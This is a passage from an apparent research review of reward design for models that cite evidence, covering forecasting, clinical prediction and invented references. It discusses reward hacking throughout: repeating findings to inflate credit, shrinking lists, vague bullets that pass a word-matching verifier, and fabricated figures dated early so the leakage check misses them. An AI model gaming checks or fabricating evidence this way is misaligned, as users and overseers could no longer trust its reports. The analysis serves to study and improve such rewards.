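Together, the coverage and count gates apply the previous section's count target to citations. If an answer lists m distinct items and its reasoning cites k of them, the product of the two gates is (k/m) × min(m/8, 1), which equals k/max(m, 8). This formula is only approximate, because the floor keeps the coverage gate at 0.20 when the reasoning cites less than a fifth of the list. The count gate also ignores repeated items, but the program recognises a repeat only if the wording is identical apart from capital letters, so a paraphrase counts as a new item.

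An answer in the style of version 3, with four items, all cited, and 70 words of reasoning, now keeps 0.5 × 0.58, or 29 percent, of its accuracy score. A perfect forecast in that style therefore earns the same reward as a forecast with an accuracy of 0.29, eight cited items, and 120 words. The gates can also outweigh small differences in accuracy. If every item is cited and the reasoning is long enough, an answer with seven items and an accuracy of 0.70 earns 0.61, while an answer with eight items and an accuracy of 0.63 earns 0.63.

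Zhang and Stadie intend the length gate to catch shallow reasoning that only restates the evidence, but the gate just counts words. The Patty Mills answer passes even though about 117 of its 140 words of reasoning restate the ten listed items one after another, and a single sentence draws the conclusion.

In leakage mode, a completion with n leaked items earns exp(−0.5n). A clean one also earns 0.05 times the coverage gate and 0.02 times the count gate, for a maximum of 1.07. The count bonus is too small to remove the incentive for short lists. Going from eight items to four lowers a clean completion's reward by 0.01, but at the 35B model's original salary leakage rate, it raises the expected leakage reward by about 0.14, assuming items leak independently. Under the same assumption and with full coverage, dropping one item from a list of eight raises the expected reward whenever items leak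 more than about 0.5 percent of the time. Performance mode therefore has to provide most of the incentive to keep lists long.

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages within each group, and Zhang and Stadie add an adjustment for how a completion's reward compares with its batch average. They then apply a KL penalty to each token's advantage. They take the logarithm of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the untrained model, subtract the batch average of that logarithm, and lower the advantage by 0.05 times the result. If the batch average is zero, a token that has become twice as probable loses about 0.035, which is small compared with typical advantages of around 1. Because the formula subtracts the average, a drift that affected every token equally would incur no penalty.

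The KL penalty also skips JSON punctuation and field names. After each item in a JSON list, a comma introduces another item and a closing bracket ends the list, so the penalty appears to exempt the tokens that most directly set the number of evidence items. It can still affect the number indirectly by keeping the wording of the items close to the untrained model's.

The formulas for version 4 may not match the code. The table of training settings still includes a leakage weight that falls from 0.95 to 0.80, as in version 1, and a coverage target of 0.80, but neither appears in the formulas. If the code did use the coverage target, citing 80 percent of a list may have been enough for full credit.

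### Leakage, accuracy and coverage after training

The next table compares each model before and after training with version 4 on questions held out from training. The untrained model received the same prompt, including the ban on later information.

| Task and model | Leaked items | Accuracy score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, 30B | 5.4% → 2.5% | 0.584 → 0.625 | 94.6% → 99.3% |
| Stocks, 35B | 12.7% → 2.4% | 0.690 → 0.630 | 88.4% → 95.7% |
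| Salaries, 30B | 8.1% → 3.7% | 0.607 → 0.658 | 83.0% → 91.2% |
| Salaries, 35B | 11.9% → 1.7% | 0.558 → 0.631 | 80.0% → 92.0% |
| Legal cases, 30B | 2.2% → 0.7% | 0.757 → 0.804 | 61.7% → 75.7% |
| Legal cases, 35B | 2.1% → 0.6% | 0.675 → 0.741 | 69.0% → 74.1% |

Leakage fell in all six cases, and accuracy rose in five. Zhang and Stadie attribute the exception, the 35B model's stock rankings, to the untrained model's use of information from after the cutoff. That explanation is reasonable, since that model leaked in one item out of eight. The legal scores equal one minus the squared error of the predicted probability, so a forecaster who always answers 50 percent would score 0.75, slightly above the trained 35B model's 0.741.

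The leakage figures come from the same date check that supplied the training reward, so a policy that learned to choose dates that satisfy the verifier would appear to leak less. To test the verifier for false alarms, Zhang and Stadie asked the untrained models about events from early 2026, which were too recent for the models to know about. The verifier flagged at most 0.7 percent of the items on any task. It therefore rarely flags clean evidence, but this test doesn't measure how often it misses a leak.

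Coverage held up well on stocks and salaries, so the collapse of version 1 did not recur there. The legal results are less consistent. On the held-out test, the 30B model gained 14 percentage points, but only 15 percent of its answers cited at least 90 percent of their evidence. The 35B model gained about 5 points on that test, but in the validation checks during training its legal coverage fell from 70.3 to 66.4 percent, its leakage rose from 2.3 to 2.8 percent, and its accuracy fell from 0.765 to 0.746.

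These changes are small for a validation set of roughly 90 cases. The two comparisons may also involve different checkpoints, because the validation figures describe the model at the end of training, while for the main test Zhang and Stadie reported whichever saved checkpoint best combined low leakage with readable answers. Still, a coverage gate that multiplied the whole performance reward made no clear difference to this model's legal answers. Zhang and Stadie say legal coverage was low because procedural history and statutory interpretation are hard to break into separate citable items. The legal runs were also shorter, at 69 to 100 steps, compared with more than 200 for the other tasks.

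Coverage can rise without the reasoning citing more evidence. In a published example about five energy companies, the untrained model cited 10 of its 20 items and the trained model cited all 10 of its items, so coverage doubled while the number of citations stayed the same.

### Did version 4 eliminate template collapse?

Zhang and Stadie write that the additions in version 4 eliminated template collapse. Their one supporting finding is that in all six final runs, the number of evidence items and the length of the reasoning stayed within one standard deviation of the untrained model's distribution. They give neither the standard deviation nor the averages after training. The three answers they print from trained models fit the claim, listing 10, 10 and 7 items, all more than the lists in version 3.

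But the paper defines template collapse as convergence on a number of items that is both minimal and fixed, and this criterion detects only a minimal number. A policy that listed exactly eight items for every question would fall in the middle of the untrained model's range, and a count target of eight rewards that behavior. On the three questions with printed answers, the untrained model listed 20, 7 and 6 items. Three questions are too few to show that training made the lists more uniform, but the paper could easily have reported the spread of counts across all the test questions.

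It is also unclear which addition helped. Version 4 introduced the count gate, the length gate, the small count bonus and the KL penalty together, and the paper has no ablations (runs that remove one component and keep the rest). Zhang and Stadie credit the quality gates and the KL penalty jointly in one place, but elsewhere they credit the KL penalty alone with preventing an earlier "mode-collapse". Judging from the formulas alone, the count gate seems the likelier cause of the longer lists, because halving a list of eight halves the reward in performance mode, while the KL penalty is weak and doesn't apply to the punctuation that ends a list.

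Comparisons between the other versions are weaker still. Zhang and Stadie don't name the model that failed under version 1, and the one that failed under version 2 does not appear in the final results. Versions 3 and 4 are the only consecutive versions for which they identify the same model, the 35B. They also don't report repeating any version with a different random seed. The sequence is good evidence that these failures can happen, but much weaker evidence of what fixed them.

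The paper's formal result on "reward hacking resistance" covers only one kind of hacking. It shows that under the mode switch, with large enough groups, a policy can't gain by accepting leaks in exchange for more accurate forecasts. Invented evidence with early dates doesn't count as leakage, so the result doesn't apply to it.

### False evidence that passes every gate

The prompt told the model not to fabricate numbers and to describe a fact in general terms if it was unsure of the figure, but the reward did not enforce this. Besides the wrong scoring average and the extra championship, the trained model's answer about Patty Mills gave the league's salary cap as $109.2 million, while the answer from the system that searched the web gave $112.4 million.

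The energy example allows a stricter test because companies publish their revenue. The forecast had a cutoff of 1 December 2019, and the trained model listed third-quarter revenue for all five companies. It listed $1.2 billion for Targa Resources, up 5 percent on the year before, but Targa Resources (2019) had announced $1.90 billion, down 36 percent. It listed $32.5 billion for Chevron, up 7 percent, but Chevron (2019) had reported a fall from $42 billion to $35 billion. Halliburton (2019), the oilfield services company in the group, reported a decline three times as steep as the one the model listed. The other two comparisons use quarterly filings by Marathon Petroleum and Occidental Petroleum.

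| Company | Reported revenue, third quarter of 2019 | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon Petroleum | $31.0 billion, up 35% | $25.8 billion, up 12% | $23.1 billion, up 12% |
| Targa Resources | $1.90 billion, down 36% | $1.2 billion, up 5% | $1.8 billion, up 15% |
| Chevron | $35 billion, down 17% | $32.5 billion, up 7% | up 10% |
| Halliburton | $5.55 billion, down 10% | $5.1 billion, down 3% | down 11% |
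| Occidental Petroleum | $5.69 billion, up 9% | $8.9 billion, up 10% | down 14% |

Every revenue level on the trained model's list is off by about 7 percent or more, and the figure for Occidental is more than 50 percent too high. A later filing by Occidental Petroleum revised the quarter to $5.86 billion, which barely changes the comparison. The dates are much more accurate. The model gave the exact publication dates for Targa and Chevron and missed Halliburton's by ten days. The answer had ten items, all cited and none flagged, so it earned full marks from both the coverage gate and the count gate.

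The other five items give each company's stock price change in the first quarter of 2019. These changes rank the companies in exactly the same order as the revenue growth figures, and the model's forecast follows that order too. Among real companies, the two orders rarely match so closely. The model may have invented the evidence to fit its ranking, or based the ranking on figures it had already invented, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

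The habit predates this training, since the untrained model's figures were also wrong. Some of the items the verifier flagged as leaks also appear to be false. The untrained model listed closing prices for all five energy companies on 29 May 2020, six months after the cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie describe these as the exact prices. Based on these and the November prices on the same list, Halliburton would have the best return of the five, at 8.4 percent, and Chevron the worst, at 4.3 percent. Chevron actually came first and Halliburton third, so at least some of the prices are almost certainly invented.

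A legal example has the same problem. In *Luther v. Berryhill*, a dispute over disability benefits, the petitioner won, and the cutoff is 4 June 2018, the date the outcome became public. The untrained model listed a district court ruling against her on 29 June and an appeals court decision upholding it in August. A lower court could hardly have ruled on the claim after the appeal was over. Zhang and Stadie treat these rulings as real knowledge of later events, but they look like inventions with late dates. If so, a policy can reduce its measured leakage by giving its inventions earlier dates, without any change in what it knows.

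The trained model's answer to the same case resembles the vague, safely dated evidence that Zhang and Stadie reported under version 1. Its first four items are all dated 1 January 2018, and three of them describe the dispute in terms that would fit many benefit cases, such as the petitioner's supposed argument that the agency's definition of disability is too narrow. According to the system that searched the web, the real issue was a judge's failure to address her disability rating from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The resemblance also has innocent explanations. The prompt asks for general statements when the model is unsure, and another untrained system in the same case study also dated its items 1 January 2018.

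(Even the coverage of this answer is uncertain. Zhang and Stadie report that it cites three of its seven items, but the reasoning they print cites five.)

It is unclear whether training made false evidence more or less common. In the energy example, the trained model's revenue growth figures differ from the reported ones by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for the untrained model, but this slight improvement is on a single question. To find out, someone would have to fact-check many answers from before and after training, and Zhang and Stadie systematically checked only the dates.

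## Repeated and shortened evidence lists in a clinical model

When a model draws its evidence from a patient's record, a program can check whether the record contains each finding. Shin and Kim based part of the reward for GLoC-EHR on this check. The model lists findings from the record, then predicts whether the patient will die in hospital, stay longer than seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. In one development run, the highest-scoring answers repeated findings many times, and in another, the lists shrank by half. Both runs led to changes in the reward.

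### A model that cites a record it cannot read as text

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a research database drawn from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Each record is a sequence of coded events such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. The model gets the first 24 hours of events when predicting deaths and long stays, and the whole admission when predicting readmissions.

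In GLoC-EHR, an encoder turns these events into vectors. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, receives a global memory, which summarizes the whole record in 64 vectors, and a local memory, which holds vectors for up to 64 individual events. Because the model receives only vectors, it can't copy findings from the record's text. It has to name what the vectors encode, and it can easily name something the record doesn't contain.

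It first learned the format from about 2,500 example answers, written by a much larger model that knew the real outcomes. GRPO followed, with four completions per question and this reward:

R = r_ans + 0.10 × r_fmt + 0.15 × r_evid − r_len

The answer term r_ans is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The format and evidence terms also range from −1 to 1, and r_len subtracts up to 0.1 for answers longer than 768 tokens. The total reward is 0.30 higher for the best possible evidence than for the worst, and 2 higher for a correct prediction than for a wrong one. But when all four completions make the same prediction, they all get the same r_ans, and the small evidence term can determine the update.

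### How the verifier matches words

The verifier compares each evidence bullet with a short description of every event in the model's input, for example "lab: Sodium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma, low". It ignores function words and a few generic ones such as "patient" and "risk". A bullet counts as supported if some event meets three conditions:

- If the bullet gives a direction, such as high, low or normal, the event has the same direction.
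- The bullet and the event agree on negation and family history, so "no evidence of pneumonia" can't cite pneumonia.
- Either all the content words of one appear in the other, or the two overlap by at least 0.55 and the event contains every distinctive word in the bullet.

The overlap is twice the weight of the shared words divided by the total weight of the words on both sides, with rarer words weighing more. A distinctive word is one that occurs in no more than 2 percent of the 20,561 descriptions in the model's vocabulary. The rule about distinctive words keeps "acute on chronic renal failure" from counting as a citation of "acute on chronic heart failure", because "renal" doesn't match even though most of the other words do.

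Shin and Kim name two remaining errors. The verifier rejects "kidney failure" when the record has renal failure, because the word "kidney" is missing from the description. It also accepts the single word "Sodium" as a citation of the low-sodium event above and gives it the same credit as the full finding.

The second error is more worrying in a reward. A bullet that says "high sodium" fails if the record shows only low sodium, but one that says only "sodium" passes either way, so the model can avoid a mistake by leaving out the detail a doctor would want. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a verifier for diagnoses, which favored vague descriptions that fit many diseases. Its remedy was to compare each proposed diagnosis with related but wrong diagnoses for the same case, and to penalize any that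 matched most of them.

### Two development runs

In one run, every supported bullet earned credit, including repeats. Suppose four of an answer's ten bullets are supported, so 40 percent earn credit. Repeating one supported bullet ten more times raises the share to 14 out of 20, or 70 percent, without adding information. In this run, completions with ten or more duplicated bullets averaged a total reward of 0.63, compared with 0.15 for those with fewer than three.

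Shin and Kim attribute the gap to this dilution of unsupported bullets, but dilution may not explain all of it, because the gap is 0.48 and the evidence term can move the total by only 0.30 under the final weights. They don't give the weights for the development run, so evidence may have counted for more then. If it didn't, the repetitive completions must also have done better on something else, most likely the prediction. Comparing completions for the same patient, as GRPO does, would have been more informative than averaging over all of them.

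Researchers already knew that repetition can inflate such a score. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied measures of factual precision, which break a text into claims and report the share that a source supports. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive biographies scored above 80 percent while conveying almost no information.

In the other run, the reward divided the credit by the number of bullets, with no minimum. Over 1,880 training steps, the average list fell from 10.96 bullets to 5.63, and weighted precision, the average credit per bullet, rose from 0.18 to 0.38.

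The apparent doubling in the quality of the evidence came mostly from shorter lists, since the total credit per answer hardly changed. Multiplying average precision by average list length, which only approximates the total, gives about 1.97 at the start and 2.14 at the end. If the total had stayed at 1.97, the shorter list alone would have raised precision to 0.35. At first the model was apparently dropping bullets that earned little or nothing. After about 1,100 steps it was also losing real evidence, as the number of distinct supported findings fell from 3.09 to 2.64.

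Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, warn that a medical model whose reward penalizes the share of false claims can pad its answers with true but unimportant claims, or write less to avoid the penalty. When they trained with a fixed penalty, false claims became rarer but the score on a medical benchmark dropped sharply. Their alternative merges claims with similar meanings before counting them, and applies the full penalty only to answers that already do well on the task. With this method, the benchmark score stayed near 0.665 and the rate of false claims fell to about 0.035, compared with 0.68 and 0.08 without any penalty.

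### First-citation credit, rarity weighting and a floor of four

Shin and Kim changed the evidence term to

S = (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₘ) / max(m, 4), with r_evid = 2S − 1,

where m is the number of bullets and ξᵢ is the credit for bullet i. If the bullet is the first supported citation of a finding c, its credit is 1 − f(c), where f(c) is the share of training records that contain c. Repeats and unsupported bullets get zero. An empty list gets an r_evid of −1.

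The verifier treats bullets that match the same event as repeats, so rewording a bullet earns no extra credit. TEMPO's count target caught only word-for-word repeats. The rarity weighting gives less than full credit for a routine result that nearly every patient has. Jiang and colleagues had combined similar ideas in an evaluation measure that keeps only claims that don't imply one another and gives more weight to those that are harder to guess.

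Here is the score for a short list, with made-up frequencies:

| Bullet | Status | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, high | First citation, in 10% of records | 0.90 |
| Sodium, low | First citation, in 30% of records | 0.70 |
| Low sodium | Repeat | 0 |
| Potassium, normal | First citation, in 80% of records | 0.20 |
| Pulmonary embolism | Not in this record | 0 |

The credits add up to 1.80, so S is 1.80/5 = 0.36 and r_evid is −0.28. Removing either the repeat or the embolism raises S to 0.45, as it should. But removing the potassium result, which is true and not a repeat, also raises S, from 0.36 to 0.40. Shin and Kim acknowledge this flaw. Above the floor of four, dropping a bullet raises the score if its credit is below the list's average.

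If the model removes both the repeat and the embolism, three bullets remain and the denominator stays at four. Dropping the potassium bullet would then lower S from 0.45 to 0.40. With a denominator of m alone, the same cut would raise S from 0.60 to 0.80.

The floor of four bullets addresses a collapse that the development run had not yet reached. Lists in that run still averaged 5.63 bullets at the end, so the floor would have changed the scores of only the shortest completions and done little about the decline that prompted it.

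Rarity is also an imperfect guide to relevance. A rare finding earns nearly full credit even if it has no bearing on the outcome, while age earns none, although it matters a great deal to a patient's chance of dying in hospital. The data divide age into 126 narrow bands, each rare, so the formula would have given almost full credit for stating any patient's age. Shin and Kim therefore set the credit for age and sex to zero. As a result, adding age to a list that already has four bullets can only lower the evidence score.

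### Why the test of sufficiency became a loss

A real and rare finding may still be uninformative about the outcome, so Shin and Kim added a test of sufficiency. They reduce a completion to its evidence bullets, switch off both memories, and measure the probability p that the model assigns to the correct answer. They remove the reasoning because the model could otherwise pass the test by stating its conclusion there.

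An obvious use of this test is as a reward of 2p − 1. By an estimate that compared logged completions within each group, each additional bullet would have raised this reward by 0.029 for patients who had the outcome in question and lowered it by 0.024 for patients who did not. Presumably most bullets describe illness, so a longer list makes a bad outcome look more likely whether or not it happened. About 72 percent of the training prompts concerned patients without the outcome, so an extra bullet would have lowered the reward by about 0.009 on average, and GRPO would have favored shorter lists.

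They used the test as a loss instead of a reward, adding 0.2 × (−log p) to the training loss. A reward makes the whole sampled completion more or less probable, including its number of bullets. The loss treats the bullets as fixed and adjusts only the model's answer given those bullets, so it doesn't directly affect the length of the list.

But it also has little direct effect on which evidence the model chooses. It mainly trains the model to interpret the bullets it has already written. Shin and Kim measured how well the bullets alone predict outcomes, using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC was 0.755 for the final model and 0.707 for a version trained without the evidence reward or the sufficiency loss. But, as they point out, that version wasn't trained to answer from bullets alone, so its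 evidence may have been just as informative.

### Shorter lists with more supported findings

In the final run, the average list shrank from 10.1 bullets to 7.8, and the number of distinct supported findings rose slightly. The next table compares the model before GRPO with two models after it. "Evidence terms" means the evidence reward and the sufficiency loss together. The strict column counts only matches with a word overlap of at least 0.85.

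| Model | Unsupported bullets | Distinct supported findings | Distinct findings, strict matching | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 58% | 3.92 | 2.34 | 0.658 |
| GRPO without evidence terms | 58% | 3.66 | 2.21 | 0.867 |
| GRPO with evidence terms | 44% | 4.15 | 2.73 | 0.866 |

The lists got shorter because the model dropped unsupported bullets. An average answer had about 5.9 of them before GRPO and 3.4 after, which accounts for the whole reduction in length. In the middle row, ordinary GRPO greatly improved the predictions but did not change the share of unsupported bullets, so the improvement in the evidence very likely came from the evidence terms.

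It is harder to tell which of the floor, the first-citation rule, the rarity weighting and the sufficiency loss was responsible, because each model comes from a single training run and no run isolates any one of them. The penalty for answers over 768 tokens may also have shortened some lists.

The strict column also gives some evidence that the model did not learn to exploit the loophole with vague findings. A bare "Sodium" would fail strict matching, so exploiting the loophole would have lowered the share of findings that passed. That share rose from 60 percent of distinct findings before GRPO to about 66 percent in the final model. The test is rough because it probably also rejects many sound findings that abbreviate a long description.

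Even so, 44 percent of the final model's bullets match nothing in the record. Presumably some are paraphrases like "kidney failure" and others are findings the patient never had, but Shin and Kim don't separate the two. They also ran the same verifier on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model that had no training on these tasks but could read the records as text. Only 6 percent of its bullets were unsupported, and it cited 6.33 distinct findings per answer, more than GLoC-EHR. Yet its predictions were barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.549, so copying lines from a record is evidently much easier than working out what they imply.

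### Hiding the cited events

Shin and Kim tested whether the cited events influence the answer. They had the model write a full answer, hid the local-memory events it had cited, and had it write the answer again from the beginning. As a control, they hid the same number of uncited events of similar rarity. They did this for 2,062 cases, in which the model cited an average of 3.2 of the roughly 44 findings in the local memory.

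Hiding the cited events changed the model's predictions no more than hiding other events did. The predicted probability moved by an average of 1.3 percentage points in both conditions, and the yes-or-no prediction flipped in 0.9 percent of cases with the cited events hidden and 1.1 percent with the other events hidden. There were signs of an effect in the first 500 readmission cases, but Shin and Kim did not find it when they ran their main test, which they had fixed in advance, on 1,000 new cases. A bullet can therefore be fully supported by the record without any sign that the prediction depends on it.

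This is limited evidence that the model ignores its evidence, because it still had access to information about the hidden findings. When the model rewrote its answers, it cited 86.3 percent of the hidden findings, only slightly less than the 88.0 percent in the control. The global memory still summarized the whole record, and the encoder had already blended information from neighboring events into each vector. The predictions also hardly depend on the local memory, since a version of the model trained without it reached an AUROC of 0.864.

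Another clinical system gave a different result. In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that masking the ten most important values their system cited changed its prediction by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten random values, but no single citation was decisive.

Shin and Kim caution that a small effect can also reflect redundant evidence, which is common in hospital records. Lee and Maslove (2015), in *Using information theory to identify redundancy in common laboratory tests*, analyzed 29,149 intensive-care admissions from an earlier MIMIC database. They compared four pairs of tests, and those with the most overlapping information included creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, which both reflect kidney function, and sodium and chloride. A model that loses a patient's creatinine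 result can therefore recover much of that information from the urea nitrogen. A list that cites both tests also gets separate credit for each in the count of distinct findings, even when the second adds little.

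## Whether rewards cause models to invent references

The forecasting model and the clinical model both listed false or unsupported items before they were trained with a citation-based reward, so the reward can't be the only cause. The question is easier to study with references to papers and court cases, because anyone can check whether they exist.

### Missing knowledge, literal compliance and reward

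Suppose a user asks for a source on an obscure point, and the model replies with plausible authors, a plausible title and a year for a paper that doesn't exist. There are three common explanations:

- Missing knowledge. The model doesn't know a suitable source, and the most probable text at that point still looks like a reference.
- Literal compliance. The user asked for a source, and the model follows the request even though it has nothing to cite.
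- Reward. Training gave higher scores to answers that looked sourced, and nobody checked whether the sources existed.

Missing knowledge, compliance and reward can all contribute to an invented reference. A model that knows a suitable paper can cite it, so missing knowledge plays some part in nearly every invented reference. The dispute is about why the model invents a paper instead of admitting that it doesn't know one. Compliance and reward are also hard to separate, because developers teach models to follow instructions partly by rewarding answers that people prefer.

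*Why Language Models Hallucinate* puts the missing-knowledge explanation in mathematical form. The probabilities of a model trained only to imitate text can be used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Under mild conditions, the model's error rate when writing freely is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't sort them without having seen them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. References to little-cited papers are presumably similar, since a paper's topic doesn't determine its authors or year.

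The evidence that models comply literally with citation requirements comes from varying the prompt. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements tended to have more invalid or inconsistent references. Those written without such requirements more often made unsupported claims with no citation, so the requirements may partly change which kind of error appears.

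*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewards can encourage fabrication. Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their judgements inherits this preference, so it scores a plausible fabrication higher than an admission of ignorance. The paper does not test this argument with an experiment, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites contrary evidence that training on human preferences reduced some false statements, such as common misconceptions.

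### Why right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also argues that common scoring rules encourage guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade this way. Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing. A reward with no penalty for failures creates the same incentive to include doubtful evidence.

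Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI, where several of them work, writes in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but that most of them encourage guessing.

An invented reference has almost no chance of matching a real paper, so a model has little incentive to guess if the grader checks that references exist, but much more if the grader only counts them. Whether such an incentive has made real models invent more references is an empirical question.

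### 900 questions at four stages of training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran the most detailed test so far. He registered his hypotheses and analysis publicly before querying any model. His 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic literature and medicine, with 100 questions of each of the following types in each field:

- Known questions ask for well-known works that a competent model should be able to cite.
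- Obscure questions ask for real works with only 2 to 49 citations.
- Unanswerable questions concern works that don't exist, so any citation offered is an invention. Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and rejected any question with a near match.

He put them to twelve checkpoints (saved versions) of open-weight models. These were OLMo 2 13B, Tülu 3 8B and Tülu 3 70B, each at four stages. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. The fourth stage is the final release, which for the Tülu models adds reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. The stages after the base model are called post-training. The models answered from memory, without search.

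Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation, or a request for at least three substantial paragraphs. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. A program looked up the citations in databases, and a language-model judge with web search reviewed those the program could not confirm.

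An answer counts as fabricated if it contains at least one fabricated citation. An answer without citations therefore counts as not fabricated, which strongly affects the results.

### Post-trained models cite far more often

On obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent for base models to 56.7 percent at the final stage, but base models rarely cite anything. The next table shows each model family at the four stages, averaged over all questions and prompts. The last column shows the share of answers with citations that included a fabricated one, calculated from Naboulsi's published counts and rates.

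| Family | Answers that cite anything | Answers with a fabricated citation | Share of citing answers with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% → 55% → 76% → 76% | 3% → 34% → 49% → 49% | 62% → 62% → 64% → 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% → 62% → 80% → 80% | 9% → 36% → 51% → 53% | 44% → 57% → 63% → 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19% → 67% → 84% → 84% | 9% → 29% → 41% → 41% | 48% → 42% → 48% → 48% |

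In two of the three families, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fabricated one after post-training as before, though how often the models cited did change. For Tülu 3 8B, the share of citing answers with a fabricated citation rose from 44 to 65 percent, partly because the model cited more works per citing answer (about 1.8, up from 1.2). The comparison is rough, because a base model may cite mainly on the questions where it has something to cite. Still, the low starting rate is weak evidence about the accuracy of base models, as Naboulsi also notes.

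Rewards don't easily explain most of the rise in invented references, because 60 to 68 percent of it in each family had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. If the example answers contain references that the model never learned, imitating them teaches it to write references it doesn't know. DPO added another 12 to 16 percentage points. A preference for answers that look sourced could have contributed at this stage, but nobody has shown that the preference data favored them. The last stage changed the rate by less than 2 points in every family. This is weak evidence about citation-based rewards, since the checkable tasks in the Tülu models' reinforcement learning presumably did not involve citations.

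### What a request for citations does

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt but not the model. The next table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation. There are two sets of estimates because Naboulsi later added three checkpoints: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

| Checkpoints | Bare question | At least two citations requested | Change (points) |
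|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, original twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base, all fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, all fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The difference between the two changes, or the interaction, is 47.8 points for the original twelve models and 41.5 for all fifteen. The rise in post-trained models is nearly identical in both sets, but the fall in base models is smaller across all fifteen. The original three base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, while the Qwen base model rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent, much like a post-trained model. Naboulsi doesn't know why they differed.

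A model has the same knowledge under both prompts, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference between them by itself. Length could, since a longer answer has more room for citations. But when Naboulsi asked post-trained models for several paragraphs without mentioning sources, the rate was 45.5 percent, 28.4 points below the rate with the citation request. (The request for length did produce more fabrication on unanswerable questions, at 68 percent of answers against 61, averaged over base and post-trained models.)

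This control rules out length but not literal compliance, as Naboulsi acknowledges. A model that reliably follows instructions but can't check its references will invent some when a user insists on two. Results on the known questions fit this explanation. Across all twelve checkpoints, the citation request raised fabrication on these questions from 16 to 45 percent, perhaps because the models knew one suitable work and had to find a second. The number of citations also accounts for much of the interaction. With all fifteen checkpoints, adjusting for the number of works each answer cites lowers the interaction's odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28. That adjustment can't cleanly separate the two effects, because the request itself changes the number of citations.

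### The registered prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model probably hasn't learned it. He reasoned that a model trained towards fabrication should respond differently to obscure and unanswerable questions, whereas one that merely lacks knowledge should not.

Fabrication did not rise measurably more steeply for obscure questions than for known ones. With each stage, the odds of fabrication grew by a factor 1.09 times as large for obscure questions, with a 95 percent interval from 0.98 to 1.21, which is compatible with no difference. After seeing this result, Naboulsi discovered that he had run only twelve of the 23 registered checkpoints, which gave him a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. He added three more under a rule fixed before he collected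 them, which raised that chance to 83 percent. The ratio was then 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction.

It is debatable how much the failed prediction counts against the reward explanation. A reward that counts citations without checking them gives the same credit for an invented reference whether the question is known, obscure or unanswerable. It should therefore raise fabrication wherever the model runs short of real references, and Naboulsi found a broad rise. Literal compliance would also produce a broad rise, so the failed prediction does little to distinguish the two explanations.

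### A scorer that prefers more citations

Naboulsi also tested whether a naive scorer would rate the post-trained models' answers higher. He trained a small preference model on four surface features of Tülu answers: the number of citations, their format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the venue names looked. The preference model had no information about whether the cited works existed. On 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers, it ranked the final model's answer above the base model's 86 percent of the time.

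The preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. In the 904 pairs where both answers cited the same number of works, the preference fell to 52 percent, and 856 of those pairs were ties. So the test provides no evidence that realistic-looking details fool a scorer.

The result is also weaker evidence about real rewards than the 86 percent suggests. Half of the training answers came from post-trained models and half from base models, and the preference model apparently learned to predict which kind each answer came from. If so, it learned that post-trained answers in one model family contain more citations, and then found the same pattern in another family. Any reward that counts citations would favor the post-trained answers, but the result doesn't show that the rewards or preferences used to train these models did.

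A model may carry information that it could use to leave out a doubtful reference. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B, recorded while the model processed its own citations. On new questions, the classifier separated fabricated citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.886, while one trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. Naboulsi cautions that a readable signal doesn't mean the model knows a citation is fake. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites related evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice questions.

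### How reliable the labels are

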